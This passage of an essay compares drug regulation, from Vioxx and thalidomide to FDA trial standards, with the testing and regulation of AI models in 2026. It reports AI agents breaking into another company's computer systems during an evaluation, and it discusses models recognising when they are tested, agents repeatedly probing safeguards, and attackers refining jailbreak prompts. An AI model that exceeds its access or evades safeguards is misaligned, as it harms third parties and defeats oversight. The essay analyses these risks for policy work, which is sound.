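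A trial with a placebo group could have settled the matter, but nobody ran one for that purpose. The answer came in 2004 from a trial testing whether Vioxx prevented bowel growths. Of 1,287 patients on the drug, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. Merck withdrew Vioxx that September. By then more than 80 million patients had taken it, according to *Failing the Public Health* (Topol, 2004), which blames both Merck and the FDA for ignoring the warnings.

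Nobody knows how many people Vioxx harmed. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH* (2004), Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, gave a Senate committee two estimates of the extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths it had caused. The first was nearly 28,000, which he thought far too low. The second, based on the risks found in Merck's own trials, was 88,000 to 139,000. Both estimates multiply an uncertain risk by a very large number of users, so a small error in the risk changes the total by thousands.

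The FDA had great power over Vioxx before approving it but little afterwards. It spent more than a year negotiating a warning with Merck, and it could not order the company to run a safety trial. Congress gave it that power in 2007.

### Looser standards

Drug law has also loosened. In 1992 the FDA formally adopted accelerated approval, the early route to market that AIDS activists had pressed for. If a later trial fails to confirm a drug's benefit, removing the drug can take years. Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, won accelerated approval in 2011. A larger trial found in 2019 that it didn't work, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

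The usual demand for two successful trials is weakening too. In February, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the FDA would normally accept one trial with confirmatory evidence. Makary was then the agency's commissioner. Congress had allowed this since 1997, and the FDA had already approved many drugs for cancer and rare diseases on a single trial, so AJMC expects the change to matter most for drugs for common diseases. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former senior FDA officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

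A draft of the detailed rules followed in June. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains that the confirmatory evidence could come from related drugs, early trials, patient registries or knowledge of how the drug works. That evidence must be strong enough to replace a second trial.

A second trial adds more when the drug was less likely to work in the first place. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 really work, and a trial passes 90% of the drugs that work and 2.5% of those that don't. One trial passes 90 good drugs and about 22 useless ones, so one approval in five is a mistake. After a second trial, 81 good drugs remain and probably one useless drug or none. But if 500 of the 1,000 drugs work, a single trial passes 450 good drugs and about 12 useless ones, so fewer than 3% of approvals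 are mistakes.

The draft follows this logic. It allows weaker statistical results when there are already good reasons to expect a drug to work, and warns that the usual threshold may be too lenient when there are not. It is also stricter than current practice in preferring endpoints that matter to patients over surrogates whenever researchers can feasibly measure them. The FDA can experiment with its standard because companies must still convince it before they sell anything.

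### AI law in late 2026

Drug law gives one agency the power to require tests, decide what counts as good evidence and refuse approval. AI law divides these powers among several governments, and no regulator routinely uses all three.

| Rule | Requires evaluation? | Sets a standard of evidence? | Can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Yes | In general terms, with more detail in a voluntary code | Not by withholding approval, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
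| California's SB 53 | Indirectly, through each large developer's own published plan | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Indirectly, much as in California | No | No |
| US voluntary framework, June 2026 | No | None that the government has made public | No |
| US export controls | No | No | Yes |

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to drug law. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers must evaluate each model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", try to provoke failures, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The phrase about protocols, like "adequate and well-controlled" in drug law, means little until someone defines it.

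Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, agree to run valid and reproducible evaluations, make a serious effort to draw out a model's abilities, and usually bring in independent evaluators. They also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. Most leading Western developers signed, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The Code is more specific than any American law, though it doesn't set rules for when a developer needs a control group or how large an uplift study must be.

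Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can test a model itself, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. But developers don't need permission to release a model. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By then, few people will still be using an AI model from early 2025, whereas the FDA needed to review old drugs because doctors went on prescribing them for decades.

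The Act is more explicit about construct validity in its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. As *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* points out, those rules cover the assumptions developers make about what their data measure. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules until December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). In the United States, NIST guidance addresses similar issues in more detail, but it is voluntary.

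California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of those assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must normally report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A company that breaks its plan can be fined up to $1 million, but a company whose plan promises few tests only has to run those few.

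New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version agreed with the governor omits this ban.

These reports should help regulators find unusual events, such as a model breaking into another company's computers. Like doctors' reports, they will probably be poor at revealing changes in something common, such as how well students learn.

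The federal government has more power to stop a release but has said little about how it uses that power. An executive order of June 2026 set up a "voluntary framework", explicitly not a licence, under which developers give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) recounts these events and describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

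The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was refusing to disclose details of the framework in early November. This secrecy limits how much the framework can improve evaluation. Drug companies pay for large trials because they know roughly what evidence the FDA will accept. A developer that doesn't know what would satisfy the government has less reason to pay for a better test and more reason to build good relations with officials.

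### Who pays and who grants access?

Drug companies pay for most of the trials they use to win approval, and since 1992 their fees have also paid for much of the FDA's reviewing. The system therefore depends on the FDA's right to see the full results, inspect the clinics and refuse approval, rather than on keeping industry money out.

Outside evaluators of AI have no such rights in the United States. A developer decides whether to give them access, which version of the model they test, how long they have and what confidential information they may publish. Dave and colleagues note that evaluators may have a conflict of interest if developers pay them or buy other services from them. Even unpaid evaluators may not be invited back if they embarrass a developer.

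In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, proposed AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent work. As Dave and colleagues summarise them, the conditions cover access to the model, payment that depends on the result, and recusal. An evaluator with poor access may miss dangers, and one that earns a bonus when a model passes has a reason to pass it. Recusal keeps people with a personal stake, such as shares in the developer, out of the evaluation.

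These conditions give evaluators grounds to turn down a bad contract, but the developer can still hire someone less strict. Upjohn could not take Panalba to a more lenient agency, whereas an American AI company can choose its evaluator or do without one.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* shows both the value and the limits of access by agreement. METR used internal data from Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up AI development. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

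METR would not have published this if it only told Anthropic what it wanted to hear. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be a sound reason, but a company protecting its commercial secrets would say the same. Readers can't tell how much each motive mattered, and they have to trust METR's interpretation of data they can't see.

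The FDA keeps trade secrets too, so confidentiality alone does not make the assessment worse than a drug review. But an FDA reviewer who finds that a company has understated a risk can recommend refusing the drug, and the agency can act on that advice, whereas METR could only publish its opinion. Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said this was "based on what we expect from future models" and not on what current ones had done. Anthropic wrote the threshold, decided that it had been met, and will decide whether its own response is adequate.

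### Should a government approve models before release?

Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA emphasises its power to keep drugs off the market. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run certain experiments and cannot sell its product until the government has judged the results. They warn that simply copying this system would work badly for AI.

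One reason is that the product is hard to define. A developer can update a model, and other companies can adapt it or connect it to new tools. A model's abilities also depend heavily on its scaffold, as GPT-5.4's scores showed, so approving the model alone would leave out much of what determines them. Responsibility is spread among the companies that build, adapt and deploy a system. The harms are less predictable than those of a drug, and they can spread to people who never used the model. Carpenter and Ezell expect better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, to remove some of these obstacles.

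The immaturity of AI testing may be the most serious obstacle to requiring it at present. When Congress required controlled investigations of drugs, doctors already broadly agreed on how to run one. A law requiring adequate AI evaluations would have to rely on methods that experts still dispute, and it could lock in poor ones. But drug companies had little reason to run good trials until the law required them, so waiting for AI developers to perfect their tests voluntarily could take a long time.

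US car safety law offers an alternative, in which carmakers certify that their own cars meet the standards without waiting for approval of each model. Weidinger and colleagues describe how Congress created a safety agency in the 1960s after a rise in fatal crashes. The agency enforced standards, kept testing cars on the market and had millions of vehicles and tyres recalled by the early 1980s. A similar system could work for an AI model that runs only on the developer's computers, since the developer can switch it off. It would work poorly for one that people can download. In 1937 inspectors recovered 234 of the 240 gallons of Elixir Sulfanilamide, and the missing six were enough to kill more than 100 people. Nobody could recover that large a share of the copies of a popular downloadable model.

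AI can also do harm before anyone releases it. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation, before the usual pre-launch checks would have applied. The closest rule in drug law is that a company must go to the FDA before it first tests a drug on people.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a plan that includes controls at this earlier stage. It calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

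A wait of 90 days would give outsiders time to run benchmarks, try to provoke dangerous behaviour and inspect a developer's safeguards. It would be far too short for a study like Active Site's laboratory trial, which took more than a year. Regulators would therefore need to learn from trials of earlier models which quick tests to trust. A longer wait would allow better evidence but would delay useful products. In the 1970s, critics accused the FDA of causing such delays, which they called a "drug lag".

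David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes a regulator that serves the companies it is supposed to control. The usual charge is that large companies want rules that their smaller rivals can't afford. Active Site's study cost $1.9 million, which is 0.4% of a year's revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 19% for one that earns $10 million. California avoids much of this problem by exempting smaller companies from most of its requirements, but the exemption also covers a small company with a dangerous model.

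Better evidence supports a different worry, that the largest companies will obtain rules that demand little of them. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have let evaluators work without a licence and would have overridden some state laws. To block a model, the government would have had to convince a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

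That rule on blocking models would put the burden of proof on the government, as the old law did when Banbar's maker went to court. With evidence as uncertain as today's, the burden of proof could decide many cases. The pooled results of Active Site's trial were compatible with AI cutting novices' chance of success on a typical task by about a quarter or raising it 2.6-fold. Such evidence can't prove either danger or safety, so whichever side had the burden of proof would lose. Amodei's later plan would give the government more power than the leaked bill would, but how much more depends on whether the government would have to prove danger or the developer would have to prove safety.

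A company's support for a law is a poor guide to how strict the law will be. The drug industry accepted the words "adequate and well-controlled" in 1962, and the FDA later used them to take more than 1,000 products off the market.

### Are the incidents of 2026 having the effect of thalidomide?

The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 have led officials to act, but so far mostly under laws written for other purposes. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that its inadequate safeguards had made the attack on Hugging Face foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, has demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reportedly asked about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over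 safety incidents*, October 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

The commission is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. The FDA was in a similar position in the autumn of 1937, when it had to pursue a poisonous drug on the grounds that its name was misleading. The commission might therefore find it easier to act against a developer that promised careful testing and failed to deliver it than against one that promised nothing. Still, the investigation could change how companies test their models. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force the company to change the design of its models.

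Congress has several proposals to choose from, as it did before both drug disasters, but has not passed a comparable law. One likely reason is that the incidents harmed companies' computer systems, whereas the elixir and thalidomide killed or disabled children. Another is that politicians disagree about whether the danger comes mainly from AI itself or from falling behind in developing it. In 1962, by contrast, few people thought the country would lose anything important by keeping thalidomide off the market.

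A worse incident might well end the stalemate. Congress would then probably start from a bill that someone had already written, so the details of today's proposals matter even if none can pass now. Congress would also need an agency to turn the law's general language into specific tests. By 1962 the FDA had been reviewing new drugs for 24 years. The nearest American equivalent for AI, a centre within NIST, began work only in 2024 and has mostly tested models that developers agreed to share.

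## Where does the comparison with medicine break down?

Drug regulators can assume that a tablet will be the same in ten years and that most of its harm will fall on the people who take it. An agency that copied drug law would also copy these assumptions, but neither is true of an AI model. Some of the differences make AI harder to evaluate than a drug, while others give testers advantages that medical researchers never had.

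### Products that change within months

Active Site published its laboratory trial in February 2026, roughly six months after running it. Such a delay hardly matters for a drug, because doctors keep prescribing the same compound. But by the time Active Site's trial was published, AI developers were already selling newer models than the ones it had tested.

The faster models improve, the further behind a delayed result falls. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's estimate that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years to October 2025, which suggests that its pace has roughly doubled. At that pace, a six-month delay puts a result as far behind as a year's delay used to.

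The doubling is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Six months of progress could therefore equal 7 to 17 months at the old pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds faster progress on three of four measures, and links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up at Anthropic to AI's help with research, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

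METR's figures also come mostly from tasks that a program or another model can grade. Scores on such tasks could rise quickly while a beginner's skill with cells in a dish hardly changes, so nobody knows how outdated Active Site's result is.

Evidence that an AI model is safe goes out of date sooner than evidence that it is dangerous. Newer models are usually more capable, so if a trial finds that a model gives dangerous help, its successors probably will too, unless the developer adds safeguards. If a trial finds that a model gives little such help, the next model may still give more. A regulator should therefore set an earlier expiry date for evidence of safety than for evidence of danger.

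The comparison group changes between studies too. Suppose 10% of beginners succeed at a task using internet search, and 20% succeed with a new model. By the next study, search engines offer answers from similar models, so 20% of the comparison group succeed, against 30% with the latest model. In a third study the figures are 30% and 40%. Each study reports a gain of 10 points, although the success rate with the best available tool has risen from 10% to 40%. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues calls this a "boiling frog" problem. Researchers can avoid it by also reporting results against a fixed starting point, such as what people could do before chatbots.

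### Trials that keep running

Medicine has adapted the trial to a question that kept changing. In March 2020 doctors had many possible treatments for COVID-19 and no good evidence for any of them. The University of Oxford's RECOVERY trial started recruiting nine days after its organisers submitted their plan, according to *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*. It randomly assigned hospital patients to one of several drugs or to usual care alone. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* reports that 11,303 patients at 176 hospitals had joined by 8 June. On 16 June, 89 days after the first patients joined, the organisers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Within 28 days, 23% of the patients on dexamethasone died, compared with 26% of those on usual care alone. Among patients on ventilators, the figures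 were 29% and 41%.

All the drugs shared one comparison group. Testing four drugs in separate trials would take eight groups of patients, but testing them in a single trial takes five. The organisers could also drop one drug and add another without starting again. Eleven days before the dexamethasone result, they had announced that hydroxychloroquine did not work, and they later tested blood plasma from people who had recovered. *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* counts six of these "platform trials", which together recruited more than 100,000 patients, added about 50 treatment groups and closed more than half.

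An AI platform trial could add each important new model as another treatment. In an article for METR, one of Active Site's organisers suggests a "continuous" trial that keeps recruiting people as developers release models. Most of the cost goes on setting up the study, so adding a model would be fairly cheap. Researchers would have to compare each model's users only with people who joined the comparison group in the same months, because internet search keeps improving.

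An institute could also keep a group of people who have already agreed to take part, so that a study could begin as soon as a model was ready. This would suit research on programmers, who could return for each new model. For studies of beginners, the institute would need a waiting list of people who hadn't yet taken part, because participants are no longer beginners after one study.

But RECOVERY was fast partly because hospitals had thousands of suitable patients and the outcome was clear within 28 days. Active Site's tasks took eight weeks, and only about one beginner in 15 finished them without AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as Active Site had. A platform could save much of the year of preparation, but the tasks would still take eight weeks.

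### Thousands of copies

A tester can run 10,000 copies of a model on the same task and change one word of the instructions for half of them, whereas a doctor can't copy a patient. If the model deceives its user once in 1,000 tasks, 10,000 runs will almost certainly include a case. The tester can then replay that case with small changes to find out what caused it, but a doctor can't go back and try a lower dose after a drug has destroyed a patient's liver.

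AI can also do much of the work of evaluation, such as writing questions, grading answers and running the analysis. Active Site's organiser wonders how anyone can search hundreds of pages of conversation for places where a model gave wrong advice, and a language model could at least make a first pass.

Tests that involve only a model, without human users, should improve much faster than medical trials did because testers can repeat them sooner. Fibiger needed a year to treat his 484 diphtheria patients, and trying a better design would have taken him another year. An AI tester who finds a flaw in a benchmark can often correct it and rerun the test within days.

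Studies of people will gain less from this. Active Site's organiser thinks the main obstacle to running more such studies is a shortage of people who can organise them well, and thinks money matters less. AI can draft a study plan, but someone still has to recruit the participants, get ethical approval and supervise the laboratory.

AI also speeds up the development of the models that evaluators test. If evaluators use AI less effectively than developers do, they will fall further behind even as their own work gets faster. Their work may also be harder to speed up. METR warns that the acceleration it found may be limited to well-specified tasks, and deciding how to measure something as vague as honesty is not a well-specified task.

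### Failures too rare to see

Some of the harms people fear most from AI are rare and very large, and even thousands of runs may reveal nothing about them. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

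(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, puts the 95% upper limit on a failure rate at about 3/n after n runs without a failure. After 3,000 clean runs, the limit is 1 in 1,000. A model that fails once in 1,000 runs would still pass such a test about 5% of the time. If people used that model a million times a day, it would fail about 1,000 times daily. To bring the limit down to one in a million, testers would need three million clean runs.

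*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule of three but also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. That question matters even more for AI, because the runs are often not independent. Suppose testers run each of 100 scenarios 100 times and see no failures. The rule puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 3 in 10,000. But if the model either always fails in a given scenario or never does, the testers have only 100 independent observations, and the limit is 3 in 100.

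The rule is even less reliable when someone is searching for failures. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 gets a model to explain how to make a weapon. A test with 3,000 randomly chosen prompts has a 97% chance of finding nothing. But an attacker chooses prompts deliberately, changing whatever nearly worked and trying again. Once he succeeds, he can reuse the prompt and share it. All copies of a model share its weaknesses, whereas a drug that injures one patient in 10,000 leaves the other 9,999 unharmed.

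An AI agent may itself search for ways around a safeguard. If the safeguard stops 99.9% of attempts and the agent makes 1,000 independent attempts, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Using test results to predict failures in use also assumes that the model behaves the same way in both, which is doubtful because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

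Runs are also less independent when expert testers search for failures. If skilled attackers make 3,000 attempts based on very different ideas and all of them fail, that is better evidence of safety than 3,000 random prompts, but it is much worse evidence if the attempts are all versions of one idea. In both cases 3/*n* is no longer a valid limit, so a developer needs to report how the testers searched as well as how many attempts they made.

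Testers also have to decide what to search for. A drug trial tests a drug for a stated use, but developers build generative AI for open-ended use, as Weidinger and colleagues point out. An expert quoted by Paskov and colleagues warns that finding no uplift on one route to a harm does not rule out uplift on routes that nobody studied. For example, a model that can't help a beginner grow a virus might still help an expert modify one.

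### People who never used the product

A patient who takes a new drug accepts a risk in return for a possible benefit. Consent and equipoise are ways to treat that patient fairly. They do little for someone who catches a virus that a stranger made with a model's help, because that person never used the model and was never asked for consent.

A trial that measures benefits to users can entirely miss a small increase in the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose a model saves each of 100 million people an hour a week, but also adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an outbreak that would kill ten million people. That is an expected 1,000 deaths a year, but in most years nobody dies and users say they are satisfied in every survey.

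Medicine has a milder version of the same problem. Each course of antibiotics helps resistant bacteria to spread, including to people who never took the drug. A trial can show that an antibiotic cures the patients who take it without measuring its effect on everyone else. Researchers can sometimes capture such effects by randomising whole hospitals or towns, as the university study did with whole classes. They can't do this for a catastrophe, which is too rare to measure and would affect people beyond any one town.

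A model can also benefit people who don't use it. When a model finds a flaw in widely used software and the maker repairs it, the software's users are safer, even if they have never heard of the model. So an evaluation that counts only effects on the model's users could underestimate its benefits as well as its dangers.

### Aircraft and reactors

Aviation and nuclear power, which don't rely mainly on randomised trials, may be better precedents for rare disasters. Aircraft designers aim to keep the chance of a catastrophic failure in a critical system below about one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating this directly would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 300 years of non-stop flying by 1,000 aircraft. Engineers instead test parts, simulate flights and calculate how failures could combine. If three independent systems each fail once in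 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air within three months. Investigators put another Comet's cabin in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure to imitate repeated flights. The cabin split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. The manufacturer's own test cabin had lasted more than 16,000, because an earlier test at high pressure had accidentally strengthened the metal. Its engineers had tested a stronger aircraft than the one they sold. AI developers can make the same mistake if they test a model with safeguards that users can remove.

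American air accident investigators can demand records and examine wreckage without the airline's consent. They work to prevent future accidents and leave blame to the courts. Pilots can also report their own mistakes in confidence, which reveals dangerous practices before anyone dies. People from METR and Redwood Research took a step toward this kind of investigation when they spent six days examining the Hugging Face break-in, but they depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

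The nuclear industry has had too few serious accidents to learn mainly from them, so it relies more on calculation. The US government's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) traced how combinations of faults could melt a reactor's core and estimated the chance at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the end of 2011, five commercial power reactors worldwide had melted down in more than 14,000 reactor-years, or about one per 3,000 reactor-years, though the comparison is inexact because the study covered only two American designs. At Fukushima, one tsunami flooded most of the backup generators at once, which shows how badly a calculation can go wrong if it treats linked failures as independent.

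The study was still useful because it found that small leaks and operators' mistakes were more dangerous than the huge pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on. Four years later, a leak combined with operators' mistakes caused the accident at Three Mile Island. AI developers could learn from a similar analysis even if nobody trusted the final risk estimate. Their estimates would deserve even less trust, because they understand much less about why models fail than engineers do about why pipes and pumps fail.

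Nuclear regulators have also had to decide how much risk to impose on people who never agreed to it. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying promptly in an accident. No trial could have made that public decision about acceptable risk. A limit on each person's risk would not be enough for AI, though, because a thousand scattered deaths and a thousand deaths in one disaster would count the same. Governments may reasonably want to be stricter about disasters that could overwhelm hospitals or spread across borders.

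### How much evidence is enough?

If the worst harms are too rare for trials, governments have to decide how much evidence they need before they act. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued that policies that commit a government heavily should rest on strong evidence of risk. Their concern is reasonable, because a rule based on a mistaken guess could hold back useful products and do nothing about the real danger. In medicine, doctors restricted oxygen for premature babies more than their trial justified, and many babies may have died as a result.

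Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that the available evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study what is easy to measure. A good record can also create false confidence. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it broke up in 1986. By the exact version of the rule of three, nine successes are too few to rule out a failure rate of 28%.

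Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the campaigns of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which stressed scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. The comparison shows that companies can misuse such calls, but not that a particular call is insincere or wrong. Governments eventually acted against tobacco on the basis of cohort studies and other evidence. Nobody ran a trial that randomly assigned people to smoke for decades, so a rule that accepted only randomised trials would have protected cigarettes from regulation indefinitely.

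Casper and colleagues make their most useful argument when they distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they work. Weak evidence may be a reason to delay a ban on a type of model, but it is a reason to move quickly on rules that make developers register models, assess risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, and by their count the United States had only one fully in place in February 2025. California has since adopted several.

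Most of these measures, however, would produce documents rather than experiments. A developer could comply by honestly reporting that it had run some cheap benchmarks. If governments want trials like Active Site's, they will have to fund or require them.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. By mid-2025, most of the researchers who had called for evidence-based policy were also recommending that governments encourage testing before release, monitor harm after it, require more disclosure and protect outside researchers from legal threats. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether governments should take stronger measures, such as blocking a release, while the evidence is still weak.

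Bradford Hill, who helped link smoking to lung cancer, wrote in *The Environment and Disease* (1965) that incomplete knowledge does not entitle people "to postpone the action that it appears to demand at a given time". He thought the strength of evidence required should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, since little would be lost if the suspicion were wrong, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes.

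On Hill's approach, slight evidence of danger would be enough to require a developer to report incidents, and somewhat better evidence would justify a short delay before release. Withdrawing a model that millions of people rely on would require much stronger evidence. The possible harm from waiting to act also matters, so weaker evidence should be enough to delay the release of a downloadable model, which nobody can recall afterward.

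Governments and developers can also agree on a response before the results arrive. People who disagree about whether a model will ever double a beginner's chance of making a virus may still agree on what to do if a trial shows that one has. Developers would have to start building the safeguards before the trial's result. Active Site's organiser points out that filters for dangerous biology questions probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a developer that waited would have none ready.
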